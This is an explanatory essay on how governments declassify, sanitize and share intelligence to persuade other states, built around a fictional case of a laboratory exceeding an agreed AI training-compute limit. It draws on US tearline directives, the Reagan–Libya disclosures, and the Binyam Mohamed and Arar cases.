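# Declassified and sanitized intelligence as a means of persuading other states about AI risks

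## Why states reveal secrets to each other, and what they risk

Governments collect intelligence in secret, mainly to inform their own decisions, but they sometimes use it to persuade others. They show allies a report that those allies would not normally see, or they publish satellite photographs, intercepted conversations or their analysts' conclusions. The United States did this over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and again with the United Kingdom, faster and on a larger scale, before Russia's full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. The practice has since become routine. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, used to receive one or two requests a month to lower a report's classification. By 2024 it received them daily, according to *The Strategic Disclosure of Intelligence Requires Stronger Guardrails* (Scott, 2024).

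Governments could use intelligence about AI in the same way. Suppose states A, B and others have agreed on a limit for AI training runs, and A's intelligence service learns from a secret source that a developer in B is exceeding the limit. A's government wants other states to press B to stop, and those states will ask how A knows. If A answers in full, it may lose the source, and with it any knowledge of what B does next. If A refuses, the other states have only the word of a competitor with an obvious interest in slowing B down.

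A training run is the computation that produces an AI model by adjusting billions or trillions of numerical settings, called parameters. Engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. For a standard language model, a common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training text, and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens of text would need about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A training limit is an agreed ceiling on the size of runs or on the capability of the resulting models. Size and capability can diverge, partly because of distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can bring a model to a given level of ability with much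 less computation, so a ceiling on FLOP alone might not cover such a model. A ceiling on capability might, but then one state would need evidence of what another's model can do, which is harder to observe from outside than a large data center.

No international training limit is in force as of December 2026, so the case of A and B is hypothetical. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI developers agree on common capability limits, and Fauchet (2026), in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, was still calling on December 2 for a global agreement to back such limits. Leading AI companies did sign a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on September 29. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, pointed out that each company's own board is to handle the audits and that no public body can demand reports or punish a breach.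 A real limit could come with inspections. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders could verify and audit constraints on frontier AI development. Even with inspections, states would probably still need secret sources. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, judged that sharing intelligence is critical to verifying arms control agreements, even though it creates risks for both the intelligence agencies and the inspectors.

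### What secrecy protects

A government classifies information when it expects disclosure to harm national security. In the United States, the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three levels according to the harm an official expects: damage for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Eligible subjects include military plans, information from foreign governments, scientific and technological matters that bear on national security, and intelligence sources and methods, meaning the people, intercepts, sensors and techniques that produce intelligence.

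A is willing to reveal that B has broken the limit, but it wants to protect the sources and methods it used to find out. These can stay sensitive for decades. Under the US order, most classified records of lasting historical value are automatically declassified after 25 years, and most of the exceptions end after 50. Records that would reveal the identity of a human source can stay secret even longer.

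ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists six ways of collecting intelligence, including human sources, signals and imagery. A human source might be an engineer at B's laboratory who talks to A's officers. An intercept might be a phone call between two managers of the data center. Satellite or aircraft imagery could show the building, its power lines and its cooling equipment. A's hackers might also break into B's computer network and copy the records of the run, a kind of collection that has no separate entry on the ODNI list. A photograph can establish that B has a data center large enough for the run, but A would need other evidence, such as the network records, to show what the computers inside are doing.

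Exposing some of these also harms A more than exposing others. In *The Trump administration is revealing U.S. intelligence operations*, a Good Authority article about events in 2019, the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson described how targets respond. A target can imprison or kill an insider, switch from cellphones to couriers, or build its next facility underground. A cyber capability can become unusable very soon after its owner reveals it. This is a problem for A because the network records that would best prove its case come from access that B could close within days.

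Whatever the source, A's government has to decide whether to show raw reporting or a finished assessment. Raw reporting is what one source or sensor delivered, such as an informant's account, a single intercepted call, or a photograph. A finished assessment is the judgment analysts reach after comparing many such items. Brian O'Neill, a former CIA executive, explained the difference in an article that Columbia Gorge News republished after a large US release of declassified documents in July 2026. He wrote that a well-placed informant can misunderstand what he heard, and that an intercept shows only that somebody said something. If a manager in B boasts on the phone of having passed the ceiling, he may be describing a run that is still being planned or exaggerating to impress his superior.

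O'Neill also noted that agencies keep reports they later contradicted or discounted. In his experience, a government's files almost certainly contain something that appears to support nearly any serious allegation. So a foreign ministry that receives one striking document from A has good reason to ask what else was in the file and what A's analysts thought of it.

Finished assessments are supposed to answer that. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) require US analysts to describe the quality of their sources, separate the underlying information from their own judgments, and consider other explanations. They also define "likely" as a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" as 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" as 95 to 99 percent. Confidence measures how good the basis for a judgment is, and analysts may not state it in the same sentence as a probability. A's analysts might write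 that B's run very likely exceeds the limit, and then, in a new sentence, that they have only moderate confidence because the judgment depends on one informant. A minister trying to win over other governments will be tempted to leave out the second sentence.

Former CIA officers David Gioe and Michael Morell recommend that governments release analysts' judgments wherever possible and hold back the raw intelligence, and Scott endorses this advice. The approach protects the source and should work with governments that already trust A's analysts, but it gives other governments little they can check.

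### The disclosure dilemma

Carnegie and Carson (2019) named this conflict in *The Disclosure Dilemma*. They argued that states often want to reveal intelligence about other states' violations but hold back for fear of exposing sources and methods, and they tested the argument on nuclear cases. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, sets out when the dilemma arises. "Incrimination benefits" are what a state gains when others accept its accusation: penalties for the violator, an end to the violation, and perhaps some deterrence of the next one. "Adaptation costs" are the harm the state suffers when others change their behavior in response to the disclosure.

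A state faces a dilemma only when it has both a reason to disclose and something to lose by disclosing. If A's proof were a photograph that anyone could buy from a commercial satellite company, A would lose nothing by publishing it. If B were a close ally whom A preferred not to embarrass, A would have no reason to speak. Sometimes the target cannot adapt, or cannot do so quickly. B can hardly move a data center, though it can find out which of its engineers has been talking. Disclosure can also help states that nobody has accused. Carnegie and Carson note that satellite photographs of a hidden nuclear site could prompt other states with nuclear ambitions to move their work underground. Similarly, a third state planning its own secret training run would study A's disclosure to learn how to avoid detection.

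Disclosing evidence can give the people it incriminates a chance to destroy it. During the wars in the former Yugoslavia in the 1990s, Germany released drone photographs that pointed to mass graves. The release alerted Serbian leaders, who could then return to the sites, destroy the graves and scatter the evidence.

If a state publishes an accusation but leaves out the sensitive details, other states may not believe it, because states have reasons to lie about their rivals and an accusation without details looks the same whether it is true or false. US presidents have chosen both secrecy and disclosure, as Carnegie and Carson recounted in Good Authority. Before the 1960 election, Dwight Eisenhower had photographs from U-2 spy planes showing that the Soviet Union had no lead in missiles, but he kept them secret and the public went on worrying about a "missile gap." Two years later, John F.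 Kennedy showed the world detailed U-2 photographs of Soviet missiles in Cuba, which did considerable damage to US sources and methods. A state could also expose its source and still fail to persuade anyone. In 2019, the US military released a surveillance video that appeared to show an Iranian vessel removing an unexploded mine from a damaged tanker. Even allies questioned it, because the images were ambiguous and little else corroborated them.

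Scott, a former Australian intelligence official, thinks disclosures are becoming less damaging. Private researchers with commercial satellite images and leaked data now find things that only spy agencies once could, so a disclosure gives away less about a state's methods. He contrasts Kennedy's photographs with a classified satellite image of a failed Iranian rocket launch that Donald Trump posted on Twitter, which he thinks did less damage. He limits this claim to methods, so it doesn't cover human sources. Releasing a picture of B's data center may now do little harm, but disclosing what an engineer inside it reported would still put that engineer in as much danger as before.

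Carnegie and Carson describe another risk in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*. They argue that publicizing violations often weakens the rule that was broken, because other states learn that cheating is more common than they knew and see it as more threatening. A state that learns of B's secret run might join A in condemning it, or it might conclude that the limit is already failing and start its own run. Carnegie and Carson expect enforcers who understand this danger to be selective about which violations they publicize.

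### Allies, undecided states and the rival

How much A should reveal depends on whom it is trying to persuade. Its allies are the easiest to reach because they already exchange secrets with A, have people cleared to read them, and have seen enough of A's past reporting to judge it. *Intelligence and Strategic Communication* (Nilsson, 2025), a study for a NATO-affiliated center in Riga, describes the aim of disclosure to allies as cohesion, because a shared view of the threat makes it easier to act together. Allies can still disagree about what to do, particularly if their own companies sell chips or cloud services to B.

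Undecided states side with neither A nor B but could come to support either. Many would be in the Global South, whose governments Görgen describes as watching from the sidelines while the United States endorses its companies' self-regulation. Undecided states seldom have a standing channel for receiving A's secrets. Some will depend on B for trade or AI systems, and some will remember earlier accusations that proved wrong. The dilemma is worst with these states because they need the most detail before they will believe A, and A has the least reason to trust them with it.

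The accused rival is in a different position, because B already knows the facts. Nothing that A reveals can inform B's leaders about the size of their own training run. It can tell them only what A knows and what A intends to do about it. They will also try to work out how A found out: if A quotes a figure that six people in B had seen, B has six suspects. And because B knows the truth in full, it can spot any error in A's account and attack that error in public while ignoring the rest. (The exception is a run that a company has hidden from its own government. B's leaders might then learn of it from A, and might even be grateful.)

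According to Nilsson, a state may reveal a rival's plans to show that it knows about them and is ready to respond. This may lead the rival to reconsider, or at least force it to spend effort on countermeasures, but Nilsson doubts that disclosure alone will stop a committed adversary. Success is also very hard to measure, because when deterrence works, there is no event to observe.

### Private downgrading or public declassification

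A can try to reach these audiences privately or publicly, and classification rules treat the two differently. Downgrading lowers a document's classification so that more people, often allies, may read it. The document stays classified, and A still decides who sees it. Declassification removes the protection, so anyone may read the material, including B. The Obama administration order allows officials to declassify information that still meets the standard for classification, in exceptional cases where the public interest in disclosure outweighs the expected damage.

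A can show more in a private briefing than in a publication. Its officials can explain how good the source is, answer questions and admit what they do not know, and B may never learn that the meeting took place. But the briefing convinces only the people in the room. An ally's government may believe A and still be unable to impose costly sanctions on B without giving its parliament and voters a reason. Publishing the intelligence provides that reason and lets independent experts test the claim. As Nilsson notes, it also reaches the public in partner countries. But once A has publicly accused B, it may find it harder to settle the matter quietly.

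Anything A releases to win over undecided states will also reach B's counterintelligence officers and A's own voters. Scott notes that American citizens also read US disclosures aimed at foreign rivals. A private briefing can also leak, and a leak becomes more likely as A includes more governments.

The order of the steps matters because publication is very hard to reverse. US officials may reclassify information after its release only if the head of the agency approves in writing and the government can reasonably recover it without drawing undue attention to it. Recovering a photograph that thousands of people have downloaded is close to impossible. A government that briefs its allies first can still go public later, and it will have heard their objections before B does.

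## How a secret report is rewritten for wider readers

A cannot hand an ally its original report on B's training run, because nearly every line would help B find the source. A first has to write a version that keeps the finding and leaves out how A obtained it. US agencies call this version a tearline, because a reader could, literally or figuratively, tear it off the sensitive part and pass it on. Aftergood (2012), in *DNI Directive Promotes Use of “Tearline” Documents*, traced the current policy to a 2004 law in which Congress wanted agencies to provide information in its "most shareable form."

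### The tearline rules

The main rules are in ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination* (Intelligence Community Directive 209), which took effect in September 2012. A tearline must give the substance of a more secret report without identifying sensitive sources, methods or operations. Agencies must write it for the broadest readership that the law and the protection of sources allow.

The agency that produced the report also writes the tearline. Threat reports generally come with one from the start. Most threat reports under originator control, which recipients may not pass on without that agency's permission, must have one. National Intelligence Estimates, the president's daily briefing and finished products that combine several kinds of source are exempt. The report on B's run would probably belong to the last group, so a US diplomat in A's position would have to request a shareable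 version.

A request to rewrite a report must name the intended readers and use. It can propose wording, but the producing agency decides the final text. The agency generally answers a routine request within seven days, and a 24-hour deadline applies only to imminent threats to Americans or the United States. An agency that refuses must give a reason, and the requester can appeal to the agency's head. Showing the rewritten report to a foreign government requires consent under separate disclosure rules.

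Agencies may leave out eight kinds of information, including anything that identifies a source, counterintelligence, and material from foreign governments that have restricted its use. Another is "sensitive compartmented information," a category for specially cleared readers that covers much of what the United States learns from intercepts. An agency that used this exception fully could leave out both the fact that it had intercepted a call and what was said on it.

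Two other directives limit what the writer can do with the rest. Under ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products*, or Directive 208, from January 2017, a sanitized version must match the original in its facts, judgments, confidence levels and expressions of probability. A minister who wanted to drop an awkward "moderate confidence" could not get US analysts to do it for him under this rule. Directive 208 also tells analysts to use the least classified of several equally credible reports. If a spy satellite and a commercial one both photographed B's new cooling equipment, the analyst should cite the commercial picture. (This is different from naming a false source, since the commercial picture has to exist and has to support the claim.)

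ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (Directive 206, January 2015) covers citations, which analysts put in numbered endnotes. In a report with a tearline, the endnotes go after the main text and before the tearline, so the part below the tearline can be shared without them. Downgraded and sanitized copies should still contain some sourcing information, modified if necessary, but the agency removes all of it before a public release.

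None of the three directives seems to have changed since. The Federation of American Scientists' list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, records amendments to several other directives but none to these, although it could have missed a minor correction. ODNI added a standard for citing public and commercial information in December 2024. In January 2025, its *ICD 406* brought tearlines and similar products into the rules for sharing with non-state entities, which would presumably include AI companies. More changes may follow, because ODNI's *Intelligence Community Policy Memorandums* carries a notice that the community's policies are under review.

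Aftergood noted that Directive 209 does not explicitly cover release to the public. A public version must also be declassified, but its writer faces the same problem of deciding what to cut.

### One report in three versions

The following report is fictional, as are the people in it. The agreed limit is 10²⁶ FLOP.

> TOP SECRET, ORIGINATOR CONTROLLED. In an encrypted call on March 14, Tomas Reyl, head of computing at the Orrin laboratory, told Deputy Minister Ana Veld that the run had reached 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. He said it would be "off the machines before the inspectors are back in May." A clandestine source in Orrin's planning office, who has reported reliably for four years, saw the same figure in a memo that six managers received on March 12. Analysts judge that the run very likely exceeds the limit. They have moderate confidence in this because Reyl may have taken his figure from the memo.

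A's agencies then prepare a version for three allies:

> SECRET, RELEASABLE TO THREE ALLIES. In March, managers at an AI laboratory in B knew that a training run had passed three times the agreed limit and planned to finish it before the next inspection. Two sources with good access support this, although one may depend on the other. Analysts judge with moderate confidence that the run very likely exceeds the limit.

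The second text is accurate, and an allied government would probably find it alarming. But each cut removed something the ally could have worked out for itself.

| In the original | In the allied version | What the ally can no longer work out |
|---|---|---|
| Reyl and Veld | "managers" | Whether B's government knew about the run, and whether the speaker was in a position to know its size |
| March 12 and March 14 | "March" | Whether a call that the ally itself intercepted on March 14 was the same one |
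| 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP | "three times the agreed limit" | Whether the exact figure fits the data center's electricity use |
| Reyl's own words | "planned to finish" | Whether Reyl was describing a plan to deceive the inspectors or just a schedule |
| A call and a person | "two sources" | Which errors to look for: an informant may lie or misremember, while a caller may boast |

Without the date and source type, the ally could also count the same evidence twice. If its own service had intercepted Reyl's call, its analysts might mistake A's report for independent confirmation.

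The public version is much shorter:

> UNCLASSIFIED. Analysts judge that a developer in B is very likely conducting a training run above the agreed limit. They have moderate confidence in this judgment.

A reader of this text cannot tell whether the breach was threefold or a small overrun that B might blame on a different way of counting. The text omits the plan to finish before the inspection, which was the best evidence of intent. It also omits the date, which matters because the run may have ended by the time A publishes. It still gives "moderate confidence" but without the reason, so the reader cannot know whether A had one weak source or two good ones that might overlap.

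Both shorter versions would satisfy the rule in Directive 208 because neither contradicts the original, but only someone who has the original can confirm this. US agencies must keep the full product together with its sanitized and tearline versions, so a cleared official could compare them later, but a foreign government would have to trust that someone had done so.

### How a rival works backwards

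For each fact in A's text, B's counterintelligence officers can ask who in B knew it, when those people learned it, and how it passed between them.

The allied version contains two specific facts: the run passed three times the limit, and the managers planned to finish before the inspection. If it leaks, B's officers might find that 40 people knew the first fact, 25 knew the second, and nine knew both. They would look for places where the two facts appeared together. The memo of March 12 gave only the size of the run. If Reyl recalls that he mentioned the size and the schedule together just once, on the phone to Veld, the officers will suspect that the phone was tapped. A's editors removed the names, the date, the quotation and the word "call," but the text still points to the call because it kept two facts that came from it. They could have avoided this by leaving out the schedule, but then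 their allies would have lost the sign of intent.

B can also test its suspicions by giving each of the nine people a slightly different figure for the next run and waiting to see which figure A repeats. If A's text reproduces an error that appeared in only one draft of a document, B knows which draft A saw.

The timing of an official action can reveal that a state has secret intelligence, even when the state publishes nothing. On March 26, 1986, Libyan and East German officials met in connection with a planned attack in West Berlin. The next day, the US State Department bluntly told East Germany's envoy to restrain the Libyan terrorists. According to an official history from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes, the East Germans concluded that the United States had an agent in the planning group. US officials later said that all the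 evidence was technical and none came from a human source. The East Germans' mistake protected the real source, but such mistakes can be fatal for an innocent person who falls under suspicion.

Several releases can together expose a source even if each would be safe by itself. Suppose 200 people at the laboratory know about the run, and over a year A reveals three facts, each known to 40 of them, including the source. After the first release, B has 40 suspects. If knowing one fact made someone no more likely to know the others, about nine people would have known the first two facts, and two or three would have known all three. In a real laboratory, senior staff would know most things, so the groups would overlap more and the number of suspects would fall more slowly. But an official who reviews the third release on its own sees a fact that 40 people knew, and may reasonably approve the release.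 To see the danger, the official would need a record of everything already public, including leaks and statements by allies.

Two public copies of the NSA history together reveal more than either does alone. In one, released by the NSA, censors removed the names of contractors that tried to sell their products abroad in the late 1960s. Another, released after an appeal, names LTV, HRB-Singer and Sylvania. Anyone who compares the copies learns both the names and that a censor once thought them worth hiding.

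### Reagan and the Libyan messages

Some secret reports are disclosed without being rewritten. In November 1985, the NSA analyst Deborah Maklowski wrote a secret report on Polish helicopters for Nicaragua's Sandinista government, and soon found her text almost unchanged in the Washington Post. The Intercept's *Reagan Administration “Cavalierly” Leaked NSA Signals Intelligence* (2016) quotes her as guessing that the White House had released it "without asking and without sanitization" to win votes in Congress for aid to the Sandinistas' opponents.

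The case that intelligence officials cite most often came five months later. On April 5, 1986, a bomb at La Belle, a West Berlin discotheque popular with American soldiers, killed two of them and a Turkish woman and injured about 230 people. The same official history, *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1999), described three Libyan messages that NSA intercepted. The first indicated that the Libyan mission in East Berlin would attack Americans. The second, on April 4, told Libya to expect results the next morning. In the third, after the bombing, Libya's representative reported success and boasted that nobody could detect Libyan involvement.

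On April 14, Ronald Reagan announced air strikes on Libya and told a television audience the date, sender, recipient and gist of all three messages. Libya's security officers did not need to draw up lists of suspects, because Reagan had told them which messages to look at. He did not mention interception, but as the NSA historian put it, "It could only have been SIGINT" (signals intelligence).

Reagan also used a more discreet method, sending envoys to European capitals to describe the intelligence orally to heads of government. Time's *Hitting the Source* reported that the administration also claimed to have intercepted orders for attacks on more than 30 other American targets, and that the resulting self-defense argument appeared crucial in winning British support. The speech was for a wider audience. A retired admiral who had worked in the White House told Whittle (1986), in *Publicity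 to complicate U.S. spying, experts say*, that a government accepts this harm to its spying to get the support of its country and its allies.

The usual lesson is that Reagan won support for the strikes and lost access to Libyan communications. The best evidence for the loss is that on April 18, four days after the speech, Tripoli ordered the foreign posts of an organization called al-Marafiq to stop using ciphers. Al-Marafiq's representative in East Berlin had sent the last two messages. The account of the order comes from the NSA history, whose author had access to the agency's files, and it is good evidence that Libya changed its behavior quickly.

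It is harder to say how much of this was due to Reagan's speech. On April 7, a week before the speech, *U.S. News & World Report* printed information indicating that the United States was reading Libyan messages. The *Financial Times* published more three days after the speech. American aircraft had also just bombed Libya, and its government might well have tightened its communications regardless of what Reagan said.

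The evidence for a lasting loss is weak. Most of it is predictions by former officials, who told Whittle that Libya would change its codes. One warned that Americans might die as a result. But some of them expected access to return fairly soon, because Libya's alternative to electronic messages was couriers. NSA probably learned of the April 18 order by intercepting it, in which case it was still reading some Libyan traffic after the speech. It could apparently still break Libyan ciphers in the late 1980s. The official history may contain more evidence, but censors blacked out all of its next passage on Libya except the last word, "messages."

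Reagan also put much more than Libya's traffic at risk. Libya was a customer of Crypto, a Swiss maker of cipher machines that the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned. According to The Washington Post's *How the CIA used Crypto AG encryption devices to spy on countries* (2020), NSA had manipulated the machines' algorithms so that it could sometimes break a message in seconds when it might otherwise have taken months. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century*, a reprint from the same investigation, adds that by the early 1980s these machines provided more than half the intelligence produced by the NSA group that covered most of the world outside the Soviet Union and Asia. Iran knew that Libya used the machines, and Reagan's disclosure made it more worried about its own, but it did not act on its suspicions for another six years. The United States was lucky,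 and a state planning a disclosure about AI could not count on the same luck.

The response to the leaks caused one well-documented problem for the US government's own readers. The NSA moved its reports on terrorism into a new compartment called Spectre, and at first distributed them only on paper to a list of approved people. The State Department and the White House's national security staff complained that the reports now arrived too slowly, and the NSA had to relax the rules.

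### What the reader loses first

Even with so much detail, Reagan did not convince everyone. Hersh (1987), in *Target Qaddafi*, reported that West Germany immediately challenged the messages as proof. Some NSA experts later had similar doubts because the messages had bypassed the normal channels for translation and interpretation. According to Hersh's unnamed sources, NSA's North Africa specialists had still not seen them ten months later. The NSA history gives a more reassuring account, in which the agency's codebreakers and linguists worked through the early morning on the last message. The speech gave the content of the messages but not who had translated them or how certain the translators were, so a foreign government could not use it to judge which account was right.

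US analysts routinely record this kind of information for their own readers. Under Directive 206, a "source descriptor" can cover a source's access, motives, expertise and possible bias, the age of the information, the technical details of its collection, and the chance that someone is using the source to deceive. ODNI also encourages analysts to summarize which sources matter most to their judgments and which conflict.

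The same descriptions would help B identify the source. From "a planner who saw the memo and is angry about a lost promotion", an ally would learn that the source had access and a possible motive to exaggerate, but B could come close to working out the planner's name. A vaguer description is safer because it is less useful to B, but it is also less useful to the ally. If A has to cut something, the description is the obvious place to start, since the accusation still makes sense without it.

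As a compromise, ODNI requires agencies to label each unclassified tearline about a threat inside the United States "potentially credible" if they have a basis for judging the source credible, or "undetermined" if they have too little information. Agencies must also tell recipients if they change their assessment of a source. A could add a similar label to its public statement at little risk, but the label would still be A's opinion of its own source. An undecided state would learn more from the original report's warning that Reyl may have taken his figure from the memo, because the warning shows how much of the case could depend on one document. The version for A's allies included that warning in half a sentence, but the public version left it out.

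## Who has the right to release shared intelligence

An agency may have no right to release a public version of intelligence, even one that protects every source, if some of the material came from another agency or country. Under originator control, whoever produced a piece of intelligence decides who else may receive it. The third-party rule applies the same idea between states. If Britain gives the United States a report, the United States may not pass it to Japan without British consent. British officials call this the control principle. The supplier usually writes the restriction on the document, in a line called a caveat.

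### Asking permission in Washington

CIA's *Security Controls on the Dissemination of Intelligence Information*, an older set of US rules, required the originator's permission before even an unmarked report could go to an outside agency in its original form. For newer documents, the Obama administration's order on classification instead lets one US agency pass another's report to a third US agency unless a marking forbids it. The agency may send the report to a foreign government only if the originator consents, the president directs it, or a statute, the order itself or a directive implementing the order authorizes it.

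The main directive is ODNI's *Foreign Disclosure and Release of Classified National Intelligence* (Directive 403), which FAS dates to March 2013. The procedure starts with the report's marking. "REL TO," followed by a list of countries, means those countries are already allowed to receive the report. If a report from after June 2010 has no marking on foreign release, a disclosure officer at any intelligence agency that holds it may decide whether to release it. "ORCON" marks a report under originator control. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, recipients must ask the originator before passing it on or using it for investigative, operational or legal action.

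Anyone asking to pass on an ORCON report must name every proposed reader and use, and explain why each reader needs it. If the reader is foreign, the head of the originating agency or its disclosure officials decide whether to release it. They must find that the foreign government will probably protect the material and probably won't use it against American interests. They can make an exception for a government with weak security if the expected benefit outweighs the damage from a likely leak. The United States would probably need this exception to persuade undecided states. Officials can also show a document without leaving a copy, which Directive 403 treats separately from handing one over.

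As with a tearline, the agency normally has about a week to answer and must give a reason if it refuses. For ORCON reports, the 24-hour deadline covers more kinds of request, including those that support a diplomatic intervention. After a refusal, the requester can propose different wording. If the agencies cannot settle a dispute, the director of national intelligence makes the final decision. The president can also make the decision himself. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026) reports that most senior intelligence officials and military officers thought only the president could decide what to share about Russia's plans before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

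This appeals process works only inside the US government. The director can overrule the NSA but not Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, and the British government does not have to meet American deadlines. The order also requires US agencies to give foreign information at least as much protection as the government that supplied it requires. A president could probably publish a British report over Britain's objection, but the British might then send fewer reports.

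Britain and Canada both have laws protecting foreign intelligence. Britain's Official Secrets Act 1989 makes it a crime for an official to disclose another state's confidential information without authorization if the disclosure is damaging. Canada's Access to Information Act requires officials to withhold information that a foreign government supplied in confidence, unless that government consents or has published it. In Canadian court cases, a judge can order disclosure if the public interest outweighs the harm, but the attorney general can override the order to protect foreign information.

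### Three suppliers, three permissions

Suppose A is the United States and its finding about the fictional Orrin laboratory depends on three countries. The NSA intercepted the call in which Reyl said the run had reached 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The informant in the planning office works for British intelligence. A third state, C, supplied trade records showing that Orrin had bought 100,000 AI chips. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ per second, and the run would take about 107 days. The trade records therefore show only that Orrin could have carried out the run in that time.

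Washington wants to show the finding to an undecided state, so it needs permission from the NSA, Britain and C.

| Who refuses | What Washington can still show | What the undecided state loses |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA | The informant's figure and the chip records | The plan to finish before the inspectors return |
| Britain | The call and the chip records | The second source for the figure, and the reason for only moderate confidence |
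| C | The call and the informant's figure | Evidence that Orrin had enough chips, which outsiders could most easily check |

The British refusal would do the most harm. If Washington could not mention the informant, it could not explain that his figure and Reyl's may come from the same memo. It would have to give its confidence level without explaining it, or let the call seem stronger evidence than its analysts believe it is.

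One refusal can also block the whole release. An analytic report that contains ORCON material may go only to people approved for that material, unless the originator agrees to share it more widely. Washington could delete the paragraph about the informant, but its judgment that the run "very likely" exceeds the limit would still depend partly on him. The analysts would have to reassess the remaining evidence and might conclude only that this was "likely." If each of the three suppliers independently had a 70 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all would agree would be about 34 percent. With five suppliers, it would be about 17 percent.

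Asking C is also risky, because C learns what Washington knows, whom it wants to persuade and roughly when. If C sells chips to B, it may want to spare its own exporters embarrassment, and it could warn B. Separately, if the NSA intercepted the call under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which covers much surveillance carried out with the help of US companies, Washington can share it abroad only if that law or the surveillance court allows it.

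Some of this is avoidable. ODNI encourages agencies to agree on further readers in advance, and Washington could ask Britain and C to do so when they first hand over their material. Britain could also brief the undecided state directly, since it doesn't need anyone's permission to share its own report.

### The seven paragraphs about Binyam Mohamed

The best-known legal test of the control principle concerned evidence of torture. Pakistani authorities arrested Binyam Mohamed, an Ethiopian who had lived in Britain, in 2002. He spent about seven years in US custody or under US control, ending at Guantánamo Bay. While he faced charges before a US military commission, his lawyers sought British documents through the High Court in London that could support his claim that he had confessed under torture. The court ruled largely in his favor in August 2008, but at the British government's request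 it left seven short paragraphs out of its published judgment.

The paragraphs summarized what the United States had told MI5, Britain's domestic security service. The Court of Appeal's *Redacted Paragraphs* (2010) gives them in full. American interviewers had continuously deprived Mohamed of sleep and observed the effects. They had shackled him during interviews and played on his fear of "disappearing." He suffered so much that his captors kept him under observation for self-harm. The judges concluded that anyone at MI5 who read the reports would have understood this, and that the treatment was arguably "at the very least cruel, inhuman and degrading." The paragraphs named no informant and revealed nothing about interception.

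US officials under both George W. Bush and Barack Obama nevertheless objected to publication, warning that it could lead the United States to reconsider what intelligence it shared with Britain. The foreign secretary, David Miliband, took the warning seriously and fought to keep the text secret. The High Court at first accepted his argument but later reversed its decision, and he appealed.

In February 2010, the Court of Appeal (2010) ruled against Miliband, who had argued that publication would infringe the control principle and that this justified secrecy. A US federal court had already published findings about the same treatment, so the information was no longer secret. In a statement that appeared in Common Dreams' *Binyam Mohamed torture evidence must be revealed, judges rule* (2010), the British government accepted the decision "in the light of disclosures in the US court" and said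 that the judgment had upheld the control principle. The judges considered the principle important to intelligence sharing but kept the final decision for the courts.

It is unclear how much the ruling harmed the alliance. Global Issues' *The Seven Paragraphs that Shook US-UK Ties* (2010) reported that US officials played down claims of damage. This was easy to do because an American court had already disclosed the information, so the case doesn't show how the US would have reacted to a real loss of secrets. The British government was worried enough to pass the Justice and Security Act 2013, which stopped courts from ordering the disclosure of intelligence material in cases like Mohamed's.

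### The missing caveats in the Arar case

The case of Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer born in Syria, shows what can happen when a supplier loses control of its information. US officials detained him at a New York airport in September 2002 and sent him to Syria, which imprisoned him for almost a year and tortured him. A Canadian commission of inquiry under Justice Dennis O'Connor reported in 2006 that the Royal Canadian Mounted Police had given US agencies its investigation files without caveats, against its own policy. The police had also described Arar and his wife, with no basis, as Islamic extremists suspected of links to al-Qaeda. O'Connor concluded that the Americans had very likely relied on Canadian information when they sent Arar to Syria. Canada later apologized and paid him C$10.5 million.

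A caveat would have required US officials to ask before using the files against Arar. Canada had no way to enforce one, but a request would have given the police a chance to correct their mistake. An undecided state could make a similar error with intelligence about AI. If it received a tentative report about Orrin without restrictions, it might impose sanctions on the wrong company or pass the accusation to a fourth government as established fact.

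Secrecy also made it harder for Canadians to learn what had happened. Their government censored parts of O'Connor's report. In 2007, a judge ordered the release of some of these passages, which showed that Canadian intelligence officials had suspected at the time that the United States might send Arar abroad for harsh interrogation.

### What happens when partners lose trust

Defenders of the third-party rule usually argue that partners would stop sharing intelligence without it. A more practical reason is that the recipient often cannot tell what is dangerous to reveal. Britain would probably not tell Washington who its informant at Orrin is, so Washington might see no harm in publishing the 3.7 × 10²⁶ figure. MI6 would know that only six managers had received the memo containing it, and that publishing it could expose the informant.

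A dispute between the United States and South Korea suggests that states sometimes act on the threat to stop sharing intelligence. *US-S. Korea intelligence rift adds to bilateral strains* (Teo, 2026) reported that the dispute began in March 2026, when Washington objected to a public statement by South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, about an unconfirmed North Korean uranium enrichment site at Kusong. By October, US limits on some intelligence about North Korea had lasted six months, according to *Experts see no quick fix for Korea-US intelligence rift* (Park, 2026). South Korea's intelligence agency also missed a June meeting with the United States and Japan on North Korean cyber threats, which *US expects S. Korea to 'uphold' alliance standards amid intelligence cooperation concerns* (Yonhap, 2026) described as an exclusion.

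Chung denies that he caused the restrictions. *Unification minister rejects blame for US alliance tensions* (Park, 2026) reports that he told journalists he had already named Kusong in July 2025, while speaking as a lawmaker. If so, Washington may have punished him for repeating something already public, although a statement can look like official confirmation when it comes from a minister rather than a lawmaker. *South Korean officials can't agree on why US curbed intel sharing* (Oh, 2026) reports that officials still disagree about the cause. The cut was also partial, and South Korea's intelligence agency insists that cooperation continues on missiles, conventional forces and cybersecurity.

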